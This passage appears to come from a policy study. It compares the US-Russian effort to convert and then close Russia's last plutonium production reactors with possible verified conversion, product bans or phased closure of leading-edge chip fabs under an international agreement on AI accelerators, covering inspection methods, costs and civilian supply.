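Removing the uranium-238 also created a safety problem. The uranium-238 had been absorbing surplus neutrons, so the designers had to add another absorber. They could not use fuel from Russia's civilian power reactors, because it was too long for the machinery that dropped used fuel out of the bottom of the core. That fuel would also have let the chain reaction speed up if the reactor lost its cooling water, a fault that contributed to the Chernobyl accident.

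Kurchatov and Pacific Northwest proposed stacking fuel and absorber pieces in the same channel, with one absorber every four to seven pieces. Dmitriev preferred ring-shaped fuel with an absorber running down the middle. His argument was about reactivity, a measure of how strongly a reactor tends to speed up its chain reaction. A cold core is the most reactive, because heat and the waste products that build up later both slow the reaction down. The control rods therefore have to hold back enough reactivity to cover both effects, and regulations required a further margin of 1 percent. His figures, in percent, take the worst case for the stacked design:

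| | Stacked fuel and absorbers | Ring-shaped fuel |
|---|---|---|
| What the control rods can hold back | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Required safety margin | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Loss of reactivity as the core heats up | −7.0 | −3.5 |
| Loss as waste products build up | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Left over for errors | −1.5 | +2.0 |

In that worst case, the rods could not reliably keep a cold reactor shut down. Dmitriev wanted a surplus because engineers could check only part of the calculation by experiment before running the reactor at power. Von Hippel and Bunn report that he also worried about hot spots in the middle of the stacked fuel.

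### The dispute over weapon-grade uranium

The fuel that would have cut plutonium output most was uranium enriched to 90 percent, which can be used in a bomb. Weapon-grade uranium is easier to use than plutonium because a bomb maker can fire one piece into another, as in the Hiroshima bomb, which its designers never tested beforehand. Von Hippel and Bunn thought using this fuel would be more dangerous than continuing to produce the plutonium. The plan meant making hundreds of thousands of pocket-sized fuel pieces a year and moving them hundreds of miles to the reactors, whereas the plutonium traveled only a short distance inside a guarded site. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a simple bomb, so three tons of the fuel would have been enough for more than 100.

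The Russian managers wanted weapon-grade fuel because about 100 of the 2,700 channels in each reactor already used it, and they expected a familiar fuel to get through licensing faster. The alternative was uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which is very hard to use in a weapon. Russia would have needed a new or modified plant to blend it, which would have cost roughly $10 million and taken about eight months.

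In 1996 the American agencies agreed to develop both fuels and choose between them later, but the Pentagon's project managers quietly dropped the low-enriched one. Pacific Northwest then claimed in a draft study that switching to low-enriched fuel would cause a two-year delay or add $60 million, plus $40 million in fuel costs over eight years. Von Hippel and Bunn obtained the study and disputed its figures. Argonne National Laboratory, which had been converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel since 1978, also found no significant extra cost. In 1999 the US government settled on weapon-grade fuel first and a second conversion later, without explaining why Minatom would convert the reactors twice.

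Von Hippel and Bunn took part in this dispute, so their account is hardly neutral, but the project's managers eventually accepted their view. By September 2000 the managers had given up weapon-grade fuel and replaced the stacked design with ring-shaped fuel, which GAN approved of. The Russian chief designer said that low-enriched fuel would be much cheaper. Both changes were sensible, but they meant restarting the licensing almost from the beginning only months before the deadline.

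### How monitors would have checked a converted reactor

American monitors would have made two main checks, according to fact sheets reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy. They would have measured random samples of fresh fuel to confirm that it was the agreed type, and installed devices where fuel left the reactors to confirm that operators discharged it only on schedule.

To make weapon-grade plutonium, an operator would have had to load natural uranium or remove the fuel early, and monitors should have noticed either without analyzing the plutonium itself. This was an advantage because Russia still treated the exact composition of its weapon-grade plutonium as secret.

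This is the best model in the reactor record for checking a converted fab, but nobody tried it because Russia never converted a reactor.

### Why the plan failed

The American departments lost nearly a year quarreling over who should run the project. The decision to go ahead came in January 1996, after they had submitted their budgets for the following year. The Pentagon was willing to consider paying only if another agency found the first $10 million, the project had clear milestones, and the Pentagon managed it without the Pacific Northwest laboratory. DOE replied that the laboratory had the expertise and that the Russians trusted it. The Russians were likely to suspect the Pentagon of using the project to gather intelligence.

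Licensing was a more serious obstacle. The converted reactors would serve only civilian purposes, so Russian law required them to have a license from GAN. Dmitriev had run the two Seversk reactors and knew them better than almost anyone. Pacific Northwest's team leader published a reply dismissing his concerns, and the team went ahead with its design. In September 1999 Dmitriev complained to both American departments that the safety analyses were inadequate. According to Bleek's *U.S., Russia Reassess Reactor Conversion Agreement*, Russian regulators warned that month that the reactors were in such poor condition that conversion could lead to an accident like Chernobyl.

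The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (1999) says that GAN had opposed core conversion from the beginning. Dmitriev's own paper is more favorable. He thought the technical problems were manageable and allowed 18 to 24 months for the final design and safety analysis, followed by 12 to 16 months for the conversion. If work had started when the 1997 agreement was signed, it would have finished between March 2000 and January 2001. The deadline of 31 December 2000 therefore left almost no time for a dispute with the regulator.

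Meanwhile, conversion lost its price advantage:

| Option | Estimate in 1995–96 | Estimate in early 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Core conversion | $160 million, of which the US would pay half | $300 million to $335 million for the US alone |
| Fossil-fuel plants | $700 million to $1 billion | $230 million to $335 million |
| New nuclear plants | $1 billion to $3 billion | No longer under serious discussion |

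The total cost of conversion had roughly doubled, and after the financial crash of August 1998 Russia said it could not pay its half. Minatom gave a lower estimate for fossil-fuel plants, partly because the plan no longer included heat for the open city of Tomsk. The governments abandoned conversion partly because of this estimate, which was far too low. By 2004, GAO was reporting that the plants might cost as much as $1 billion.

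Minatom told the Americans in December 1999 that it might abandon conversion, and the United States suspended the work in early 2000. Kudrik (2001) reports that Minatom changed its mind in March and proposed using the fuel of Chernobyl-type reactors, a fuel that the designers at Seversk had rejected years before. *Plutonium reactor continues operation without conversion* (Kudrik, 2000) reports that in June the director of the Zheleznogorsk complex said its reactor would run for at least another ten years. By 2001 the two governments had chosen to build fossil-fuel plants instead. The United States spent about $42.5 million, in 2003 dollars, on the conversion effort from fiscal year 1994 to 2001, according to GAO.

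In 2003 DOE made a more modest proposal, to lengthen summer maintenance stops and close individual reactors early while the new plants were being built. This could have cut plutonium output by up to a quarter, about a third of a ton a year. Minatom at first helped work out the options but refused that November, saying it preferred to focus on closing the reactors. A State Department official thought the real reason was that Americans would have needed access to the running reactors to verify the cut. As in 1994, access to working plants was harder to get than access to closed ones.

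### Three ways to convert a fab

| Type of conversion | What happens to output of AI accelerators | What the owner would need to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Product ban: the line stays the same but may not make AI accelerators | Falls to whatever the inspectors miss | A set of masks, then about three months to make the chips |
| Downgrade: the owner removes the most advanced tools | The newest designs stop, but older ones may still be possible | The removed tools, and about a year to install them |
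| Product switch: the owner re-equips the line for analog chips or memory | The line stops making processors | Different tools, a working process and engineers who know it |

A product ban resembles what operators did with the N reactor. The ban would cost the owner little beyond the lost AI business, but the fab could return to making accelerators at any time. A new mask set for a leading-edge chip costs tens of millions of dollars, which is not much for a government that wants AI chips, and the owner might have kept the old set. Inspectors would therefore have to watch a converted line continuously for as long as the agreement lasted.

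A downgrade would be harder to undo, but removing the EUV machines would not be enough. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI accelerator of 2020 to 2022, on a 7-nanometer process without EUV, and SMIC makes AI processors without it now. To prevent the fab from making such chips, inspectors would also have to remove the immersion lithography machines, which print through a thin film of water. The fab would then be limited to roughly the 65-nanometer processes of the mid-2000s. It could make many of the chips in cars and appliances, but not modern phone or server processors.

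A fab switched to making DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, could end up supplying parts for AI accelerators elsewhere, because the layers in high-bandwidth memory are a form of DRAM. An agreement could allow only flash memory, which stores files, or it could allow DRAM but ban the equipment that makes vertical connections through each chip. High-bandwidth memory needs these connections, but ordinary DRAM mostly does not. Analog chips, which handle signals such as sound, temperature and voltage, would be safer still because they use old processes and have little in common with AI accelerators.

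### Texas Instruments and the Lehi fab

A fab in Lehi, Utah, shows that switching products is practical. Micron had used it to make 3D XPoint, an unusual type of memory that was faster than flash and kept its data without power. In June 2021, Texas Instruments agreed to buy the fab for $900 million to make analog and embedded chips, which control machines and appliances. Electronic Design's *TI to Buy Micron's 3D XPoint Memory Chip Fab for $900 Million* (2021) describes the plan as re-equipping the fab, not just changing its product.

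Texas Instruments had completed its purchase of the fab by late October 2021, according to Evertiq's *TI is now the owner of a 300mm fab in Utah* (2021). About a year later, in December 2022, the company's *TI’s latest 300-millimeter wafer fab in Lehi, Utah, begins production* (2022) announced that production had started, using 65- and 45-nanometer processes. The company expected to invest $3 billion to $4 billion in the fab over time, several times the purchase price. In its purchase announcement, *TI to acquire Micron 300-mm semiconductor factory* (2021), it had also said it expected to lose about $75 million a quarter in 2022 because the fab would be underused.

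Micron planned to remove many of the old tools. Tom's Hardware's *Micron to Sell 3D XPoint Fab to Texas Instruments for $900 Million* reports that Micron expected to recover another $600 million from tools and other assets by selling some and moving others to its own factories. SemiAnalysis' *Micron Sells 3D X-Point Lehi, Utah Fab to Texas Instruments For $1.5B* adds that Texas Instruments got no rights to the 3D XPoint technology. Texas Instruments therefore lacked some of the equipment, and the legal right, to make 3D XPoint. Lehi stopped producing it, and restarting would have been slow and expensive.

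This was a commercial sale, however, and Micron was glad to be rid of a fab that had been losing money. The owner of a profitable leading-edge fab would be giving up much more. Lehi also didn't make leading-edge processors, so it is only a rough guide to how long converting such a fab would take. Under an agreement on AI chips, inspectors would also have to track the removed tools, because sending them to another of the owner's factories, as Micron planned to do, could move the restricted production there.

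Texas Instruments offered jobs to everyone at the fab. An offer like that would make a conversion easier to accept politically, and it would also keep together people who know how to run a fab. Core conversion appealed to Minatom for a similar reason, because thousands of jobs depended on the reactors.

### How much of the leading edge makes AI chips

The case for conversion over closure depends on how much of a fab's output is harmless. The processor in Nvidia's H100 accelerator is a die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) of 814 square millimeters, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

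dies = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

Some of the dies will be defective, though chipmakers can still use many of these by switching off the faulty parts. If two thirds of the dies are usable, a wafer yields 42. Nvidia's more recent Blackwell and Rubin designs each join two dies of about this size, so one wafer makes about 21 accelerators.

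Chipmakers do not publish how many accelerators they make. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and if roughly half were made in the past year, production is about 10 million a year. If each has two large dies, they take about 480,000 wafers a year, or 40,000 a month. TSMC's 5-nanometer and newer lines process perhaps 350,000 wafers a month, so AI accelerators use about 11 percent of them. If production is between 5 million and 15 million accelerators a year, the share is between 6 and 17 percent. Including the other chips in AI servers would raise the share, and it is probably much higher on the 3-nanometer lines that make the newest accelerators.

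So closing these lines would stop about eight wafers of phone, computer and other processors for every wafer of AI accelerators. That is a strong argument for a product ban, but it also means inspectors would be looking for a small number of AI wafers among a very large number of others. If a chipmaker secretly used 1 percent of this capacity for AI, it could make about 880,000 accelerators a year, or more than 4 percent of the world's current stock.

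### Telling an AI accelerator from other chips

Inspectors at a converted fab could start with the masks, which play much the same role as fuel in a reactor. They could register every mask set, seal the unapproved ones and compare the patterns with approved designs. AI accelerators have large areas of repeated circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, but so do graphics processors, and phone processors have smaller ones. A designer could describe an AI chip as a graphics or server chip, and inspectors would need to understand the whole design to challenge that. Chip designers would be very reluctant to show it to them. An owner could also smuggle in an unregistered set, since each mask is a plate only about 15 centimeters across.

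Die size is much easier to check, because a camera can count the dies on a finished wafer without revealing how they work. A wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimeters each, compared with 63 H100s. But some server processors also use large dies, and a designer can split an accelerator into small ones. AMD already does this for commercial reasons. Its MI300X has eight computing dies of about 115 square millimeters each.

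High-bandwidth memory connects to the processor through more than a thousand data lines per stack. An inspector with a microscope could see the dense rows of contacts for these lines along the edge of the die. Phone processors and most server processors lack them. But the MI300X would pass this check as well, because its memory connections are on separate dies made with an older process. A designer could also do without high-bandwidth memory. Groq, an American chip company, built AI processors that kept their data on the chip, although running a large model took hundreds of them.

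The product is much harder to disguise at the packaging plant, where an inspector can see the small dies and memory stacks together and test the finished chip. The owner's best way around this would be to send the dies to an undeclared packaging plant or store them until the agreement collapsed. Either would be easier than hiding a fab, but an undeclared plant would need high-bandwidth memory, and only three companies make nearly all of it.

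Testing finished chips has a weakness too, because a manufacturer can limit a chip's performance and remove the limit later. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally released software that removed the restriction on one model. Inspectors would need to know what the hardware could do with every limit removed.

Chip designers also adapt to whatever an agreement measures. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second so the ban didn't cover it. The United States rewrote the rule a year later. A reactor operator can't do anything similar, because physics determines how much plutonium-240 builds up in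 the fuel. An agreement on chips would need a technical body that could change the definition quickly, and all the parties would have to accept its changes.

These checks would be more useful together, because a chip that evaded all of them would usually be slower or more expensive to make. The most promising combination would be tracking high-bandwidth memory, inspecting packaging plants and counting the wafers leaving each fab. Most of the evidence that a fab was obeying a product ban would therefore come from other companies' plants.

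### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handled conversion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most relevant rules on converting weapons plants, and governments have used them. A country must normally destroy a former chemical weapons factory. It may convert the factory to peaceful use only if it shows a compelling need and the other member states agree. It must get rid of the specialized weapons equipment, and inspectors can then visit the plant for at least ten years.

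The treaty also requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than an ordinary civilian plant that does not handle the most dangerous chemicals. This standard is practical because no one has to prove that a return to weapons production is impossible.

Governments destroyed 74 of the 97 production facilities declared under the treaty and converted the other 23, most of them in Russia. Conversion was the exception, but it was used for almost a quarter of the plants, and inspectors were able to verify it.

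A useful version of this standard for fabs would require a converted plant to be no easier to switch to AI accelerators than a typical 65-nanometer fab. An ordinary leading-edge fab would be the wrong comparison, since any such fab can already make accelerators. A fab under a product ban would not meet the standard, because the machines that make phone processors also make AI accelerators, and its owner would not have removed any of them. A fab without EUV or immersion machines could meet it, and so could one re-equipped for analog chips.

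### Does the premise about inspection hold for conversion?

The premise that inspectors could check fabs by methods like those used on reactors has much less support for conversion than for closure, because closed reactors were inspected for years while inspections of converted reactors were only planned. The plan was good because two simple measurements could show what a reactor was making, but nobody has found an equally simple pair for a running leading-edge fab.

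The premise is reasonable for downgrades and product switches, because inspectors could check that certain machines were absent rather than judge what each chip was for. Lehi shows that a company can complete a switch in about a year, and the chemical weapons plants show that rival governments can agree on what counts as converted. A product ban could work as a temporary measure between governments willing to open packaging plants and memory suppliers to inspection, but it would be a poor basis for a long agreement between governments that expected each other to cheat. The conversions that are easiest to verify would also stop a fab from making modern phone and computer processors, so governments that chose them would have to decide how much of that supply to replace.

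## Replacing what the plant supplied to civilians

Seversk and Zheleznogorsk mainly needed a new source of heat. Russian cities typically have a central plant that pipes hot water to buildings, and in these two cities most of that heat came from the reactors. Officials told GAO that the two reactors at Seversk supplied about 70 percent of the city's heat and electricity. The one at Zheleznogorsk supplied 60 percent of its city's heat and 98 percent of its electricity.

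GAO says nearly 300,000 people depended on the reactors, but the populations it gives for the two cities, 119,000 and 103,000, total only 222,000. The rest may have been in Tomsk, a larger city about nine miles from Seversk that had bought heat and electricity from the Seversk reactors since 1973.

A heating failure can threaten lives within a day where winter temperatures can fall to minus 40, so Russia's nuclear regulator kept licensing reactors it knew were dangerous. One of the Seversk reactors had suffered a burst coolant pipe, a partial meltdown and, in 1999, an accident that threw used fuel onto the top of the reactor. The regulator's officials still told GAO that they would renew the licenses every year unless there was a "calamity".

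According to NNSA, the reactors ran mainly to make plutonium until 1993, with heat as a by-product. After that they ran for heat and electricity, though they still produced plutonium. By the time the two governments signed their first agreement, closing the reactors meant replacing that energy.

### The 2003 bargain

The 2003 agreement tied the closures to two coal-fired plants. The United States would pay to refurbish a 1953 plant at Seversk and build a new one near Zheleznogorsk. The agreed steam capacity was up to the equivalent of about 1,800 megawatts of heat at Seversk and 770 at Zheleznogorsk.

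The agreed replacement would supply less heat and electricity than the reactors had, but officials in both cities said it would be enough. Russia therefore gave up some generating capacity, which DOE counted as an in-kind contribution.

American contractors could not start work until they had access to the closed cities. The US and Russia agreed on the terms of access in July 2003, according to a DOE press release in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russian Plutonium Reactor Shutdown Agreement*.

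| Reactor | Date in the 2003 agreement | DOE's construction plan | Last agreed deadline | Actual closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE-4, Seversk | End of 2005 | 2008 | End of 2008 | 20 April 2008 |
| ADE-5, Seversk | End of 2005 | 2008 | End of 2008 | 5 June 2008 |
| ADE-2, Zheleznogorsk | End of 2006 | 2011 | End of 2010 | 15 April 2010 |

Seversk met the construction plan, and Zheleznogorsk beat it by about a year. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russia Fissile Material and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Chronology* (2009) gives a likely reason for the early finish. In February 2006 the head of Rosatom (Minatom's successor), Sergei Kiriyenko, and the regional governor agreed to cut the construction time at Zheleznogorsk from 67 months to 48. Counting from March 2006, when they hoped to start, that moved completion from late 2011 to early 2010.

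At Seversk, Russia stopped both reactors as the heating season ended, while crews were still working on the coal plant's boilers and turbines. At Zheleznogorsk, operators stopped the reactor on 31 May 2009, officially for maintenance. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009) reported that they could restart it in September if the coal plant was late. They evidently did restart it, because *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) dates the final shutdown to April 2010. That was still earlier than Russia had promised. *Shutdown schedule for Russia's last plutonium production reactor* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) gives the formal deadline as December 2010 and reports that Washington had obtained a commitment to July.

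Kiriyenko warned in 2008 that the Zheleznogorsk reactor would go on making weapon-grade plutonium if American money came late. But he also said that Rosatom was spending about $40 million a year to keep it running, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last Russian plutonium production reactor to shut down in 2009* (2008). The cost of delay probably did more to keep Russia on schedule than any clause in the agreement.

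### From $466 million to about $1 billion

In April 2003, DOE first estimated that the two coal plants would cost $466 million. By July 2006 the estimate had doubled, according to NNSA's program page *Elimination of Weapons Grade Plutonium Production*.

| Site | Estimate in April 2003 | Estimate in July 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Seversk | $172 million | $387 million |
| Zheleznogorsk | $295 million | $570.5 million |
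| Both | $466 million | $957.5 million |

(The 2003 figures do not quite add up because DOE rounded them.)

GAO had predicted a cost increase. DOE had taken its 2003 figures from Russian projections that it had not checked, and the figures left out the cost of the main American and Russian contractors. Russian inflation and wages were also higher than expected. At Seversk, DOE thought it was buying a nearly finished Russian design, but much of it was incomplete. The 2004 plan there was to replace one boiler and improve the other 12, but by 2006 the plan was to replace seven, refurbish two and add one. At Zheleznogorsk, contractors had to demolish most of a half-built coal plant because it did not meet modern standards.

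The final cost is uncertain. In 2008 both Bunnell and Digges (2008), in *Seversk plutonium reactors to shut down ahead of schedule*, put the American contribution at $926 million. Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor*, from April 2010, gives $728 million, citing earlier reports. The lower figure may exclude American management costs or be out of date. The higher figure is closer to NNSA's estimate and comes to roughly $4,200 for each resident of the two cities.

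Other countries paid very little of this. Britain agreed in January 2005 to give $20 million (Bellona 2005), about 2 percent of the total. Canada and the Netherlands also contributed to the Zheleznogorsk plant.

GAO thought Russia should pay a share, because a government that gets its power plants free has little reason to control their cost. The State Department disagreed, arguing that the Russian budget was unpredictable and that waiting for it would delay the closures. GAO was right about the incentive, but the State Department probably made the better choice. The 1994 agreement had already failed over who should pay, and the reactors were making more than a ton of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

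### Why the work was slow

GAO counted 17 American and Russian organizations that helped run the program, and DOE officials told it that coordinating them caused delays. The main Russian contractor, Rosatomstroi, was founded only in 2002. It had eight employees on the program in September 2003 and had to refer many decisions to Minatom. It also reported to two American firms, one for each site, with different management systems.

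At Zheleznogorsk, three parties argued for nine months over the value of the building site: Minatom, the company that ran the reactor, and a local power utility. The American contractor said its schedule slipped day by day until they settled. In early 2006 the regional administration and two federal agencies still disagreed about who would own the finished plant, and this disagreement held up $40 million.

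The agreement also left the shutdown steps vague. Bellona reported in March 2005 that the two sides still had no basic working plan for the shutdown. NNSA describes more progress, saying that Rosatom issued decrees in January and March 2005 listing the critical shutdown tasks at each site, and that the two governments tied those tasks to milestones in building the coal plants. The United States, which was paying for the coal plants, could then see whether Russia was preparing to close the reactors.

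These problems explain only a small part of the delay. The Seversk reactors closed about seven and a half years after the original deadline of 2000. More than two of those years passed before the governments signed the 2003 agreement, largely because the attempt to convert the reactor cores had failed. Designing and rebuilding a large power plant took the other five, which is not unusually slow. If the two governments had agreed in 1994 to pay for coal plants, the reactors might have closed nearly on time.

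### The jobs

In July 2002 a senior Minatom official predicted that closing the Zheleznogorsk reactor would eliminate 5,000 to 7,000 jobs, and closing the two at Seversk another 5,000 to 6,000. In 2003 the Russian news agency ITAR-Tass put the total at up to 9,500. City officials told GAO that finding work for the workers who lost their jobs was their highest priority.

GAO warned that Russia might keep the reactors running to protect jobs, or that unemployed specialists might sell their knowledge to other governments or to terrorists. DOE had no plan to prevent either. Its program for creating civilian work in closed nuclear cities had spent $15.7 million on 23 projects in Zheleznogorsk from 1999 to 2003, but it could not start new ones after September 2003 because the United States and Russia could not agree on who would be liable for accidents and other claims. In February 2005, 11 countries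 attended a conference on new jobs and businesses that Switzerland helped organize.

When the Seversk reactors closed in 2008, the company that ran them expected to lay off about 370 people, less than a tenth of the number predicted for Seversk. The predictions may have included reprocessing and other work that continued after the reactors stopped, and officials who wanted foreign aid had no reason to keep their estimates low. The company also had about 15,000 employees in the early 2000s, and the average reactor worker was 50 years old, so it could have moved many of the reactor staff to other jobs or let them retire.

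### The interim cut that Russia refused

While the coal plants were being built, Russia could have reduced plutonium output through longer summer maintenance stops and early closures, as DOE proposed in 2003. The State Department had found the $380,000 needed to study these options, and the Zheleznogorsk managers said longer summer stops would be easy.

GAO took Minatom's refusal as a sign that Russia was not fully committed to ending production. The State Department and DOE attributed the refusal to Russia's reluctance to let Americans into the reactors to verify the cut. GAO replied that Minatom had not mentioned security in its letter, which said that Russia did "not find it worthwhile to waste efforts" on the idea.

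The explanation about access fits the other evidence best. At about the same time, the two governments were arguing over how much personal information Russia could demand from Americans who were to work on reactor safety. They never settled the dispute, and in February 2004 Minatom rejected the whole program of 28 safety projects, worth $21 million. In December 2003 Minatom had also asked DOE to pay for a study of closing one Seversk reactor early, which it would have had little reason to do if it were merely stalling.

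Russia eventually halved plutonium production at Seversk. By December 2007 the coal plant there was producing enough energy for operators to run the two reactors alternately. The cut that Russia had refused would have reduced production by at most a third of a ton a year, or about 1.3 tons between the summers of 2004 and 2008.

Under the safety program, DOE turned down some of the repairs that Russia wanted, including better coolant pipes, because they might have lengthened the reactors' lives. The case for repairs is stronger when a plant is more dangerous, but repairs can keep it running longer. An agreement that let fabs operate until replacements were ready would also need rules on new machines, because chipmakers normally keep upgrading their production lines.

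### Plutonium made during the delay

Published figures for the three reactors' combined plutonium output range from 1.2 to 1.5 tons a year. World Nuclear News' *US announces Russian military plutonium milestone* gives 0.8 tons for the two reactors at Seversk. Digges gives 1 ton for Seversk and 0.5 tons for Zheleznogorsk. Each reactor therefore made about 0.4 to 0.5 tons a year.

After the end of 2000, ADE-4 ran for 7.3 years, ADE-5 for 7.4 and ADE-2 for 9.3, a total of 24 reactor-years. At those rates, they produced between 9.6 and 12 tons of plutonium. Running the Seversk reactors alternately in the last winter would have reduced this by only about 0.2 tons.

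The stored plutonium provides a check on how much the delay added. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that the reactors made 18 tons after 1994. They ran for about 42 reactor-years in that time, an average of 0.43 tons per reactor-year. At that rate, the 24 reactor-years of delay would have produced 10.3 tons. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the delay added about 10 tons, enough for some 2,500 weapons at 4 kilograms each.

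Russia had promised not to put that plutonium in weapons, and it is only about 8 percent of the country's total of 128 tons. A similar delay in closing fabs would do more harm. If chipmakers produce about 10 million accelerators a year, a delay of eight years would add 80 million to a world stock of about 20 million, even if output did not grow.

### Who else uses leading-edge fabs

TSMC's 2025 results, published in January 2026, give the best picture of who buys leading-edge chips. Its revenue was about $122 billion, with roughly 58 percent from high-performance computing, 29 percent from smartphones, and about 5 percent each from cars and small connected devices. High-performance computing includes AI accelerators and processors for personal computers, ordinary servers, network equipment and game consoles. TSMC said AI accelerators alone made up a high-teens percentage of its revenue.

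About 60 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue came from its leading-edge processes, 5 and 3 nanometers, which suggests that TSMC earned some $73 billion from them. If nearly all of the AI revenue, about $22 billion, came from these processes, customers other than AI companies paid roughly $50 billion for leading-edge chips. AI accounted for about 30 percent of leading-edge revenue but probably between 6 and 17 percent of the wafers. The gap exists partly because TSMC also charges for packaging accelerators, and it may also be that the true share of wafers is near the top of that range.

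Most of the other $50 billion went to phones and computers. Cars, household appliances, medical devices and factory equipment mainly use chips made with older processes, so most of their supply would continue if leading-edge fabs closed. The exceptions are mostly driver-assistance systems and in-car displays.

Memory is a separate case, because the same companies make it for AI and for everyone else. By early 2026 they had moved so much capacity to high-bandwidth memory that ordinary memory was scarce and much more expensive. Stopping production of AI accelerators alone would have helped other memory buyers.

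Civilians depend on fabs less urgently than the Siberian cities depended on their reactors, because the cities needed heat every hour of the winter, while phones and servers keep working for years after the fab that made their chips closes. But far more people use the chips. About 1.25 billion smartphones were sold in 2025. Many had older processors, but even their buyers would have paid more if the newer chips had disappeared.

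### What a sudden stop would cost

In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, estimated that electronics companies would lose about $490 billion in sales if all of Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped production for a year. They estimated that permanently replacing the capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion.

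Taiwan's contract chipmakers were then earning about $45 billion a year, so each dollar of missing chips would have cost about ten dollars in sales of finished products. The same ratio, applied to the $50 billion of leading-edge chips that go to customers outside AI, gives a crude estimate of $500 billion a year in lost sales. Lost sales overstate the harm because people would keep using their old phones, but the estimate also leaves out businesses that could not expand their computing.

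The lack of a cheap part can stop production of an expensive product, as carmakers found during the chip shortage. Many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars, but the consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would cost carmakers $210 billion in sales that year and prevent them from building 7.7 million vehicles.

The Chinese company Huawei went through something close to a shutdown of leading-edge fabs. In May 2020 the United States announced rules that would cut it off from TSMC, with 120 days' notice. Huawei bought as many chips as it could before the rules took effect that September. Its consumer revenue, mainly from phones, still fell by about half in 2021, partly because it had sold its budget brand, Honor. Huawei survived, and its customers bought other phones, but buyers would have no other supplier if all the leading-edge fabs closed.

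### The time and money for a new fab

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, about four and a half years later. Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, has put the average construction time at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, not counting the time the owner needs to finish installing and adjusting the machines. Samsung announced a fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but it was still not in volume production at the start of 2026.

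A leading-edge fab now costs at least $20 billion. TSMC first budgeted $12 billion for Arizona, but by March 2025 it planned to spend $165 billion there on six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center.

TSMC's 5-nanometer and newer lines process about 310,000 wafers a month for customers outside AI. Replacing that supply would take about 16 new fabs, each with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, and would cost more than $300 billion. If each fab needed a dozen EUV machines, ASML would have to supply about 190, more than four years of its recent production. Replacing the plutonium reactors cost about $1 billion, and any competent boiler manufacturer could supply the parts.

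### A replacement that could make the banned product

Once the cities had their coal plants, the reactors no longer served a civilian purpose, and the new plants needed no inspection because they could not make plutonium. But a new fab that could make the same phone and server processors as the old one could also make AI accelerators, so building it would only move the problem to a new site.

China has already replaced a lost supply of civilian chips with production that could also make AI chips. In 2023 Huawei returned to the high-end phone market with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometer process. SMIC has used the same generation of technology for Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

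The obvious reply is to replace leading-edge chips with chips from older processes. Many civilian products would still work, but phone processors and AI chips have shared every generation of technology for more than a decade:

| Process | A phone that used it | An AI chip that used it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | iPhone 5s (2013) | Google's first TPU (2015) |
| 16 nm | iPhone 7 (2016) | Nvidia P100 (2016) |
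| 7 nm | iPhone XS (2018) | Nvidia A100 (2020) |
| 5 nm and its 4 nm variant | iPhone 12 (2020) | Nvidia H100 (2022) |
| 3 nm | iPhone 15 Pro (2023) | Nvidia Rubin (2026) |

Every process in the table that is good enough for a modern phone can also be used for AI, but older processes make AI more expensive. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 used a 12-nanometer process, a refinement of the 16-nanometer one, and its die was almost exactly the same size as the H100's. By Nvidia's peak figures for the calculations most used in AI at the time, the V100 could do about 125 trillion operations a second and the H100 about 990 trillion, nearly eight times as many.

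A cheater limited to the older process would therefore need about eight times as many wafers for the same computing power. Matching today's output of accelerators would take roughly 320,000 wafers a month instead of 40,000, which would be hard to hide. Part of the difference comes from better chip design, so a modern design on the old process would narrow the gap. Even so, a limit at about 16 nanometers would hold back AI much more than it would hold back civilians, who would have phones like those of 2016 and servers that used more electricity for the same work.

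This is probably the best replacement available, but inspectors would still have to check the older lines for large accelerators, because a smaller secret program would remain possible. There are also far too few older lines to take on this work now, so someone would have to build more or convert the closed fabs.

### Stockpiles and phased closure

Chips can be stockpiled, unlike a city's winter heat. A year's supply of leading-edge wafers for customers outside AI would weigh about 480 tons and fit in a modest warehouse. But if chipmakers stopped producing accelerators and used that 11 percent of their capacity to build the reserve, it would take them about eight years. The reserve would last twice as long if people kept their phones and computers for twice as long, but the fabs would still have to run for those eight years first, while inspectors checked that none of the wafers were for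 AI.

A smaller reserve could still protect the users least able to wait. A few months' supply of processors for telephone networks, hospitals and emergency services would take a tiny share of capacity.

Phased closure is more promising. Governments could first ban the production of AI accelerators at all the fabs, which would free capacity for other customers, and then close the fabs one by one as older lines took over the work. Russia set a modest precedent at Seversk, where it cut output by running the reactors alternately as soon as part of the replacement was ready. Each closure would also leave inspectors with fewer running fabs to watch.

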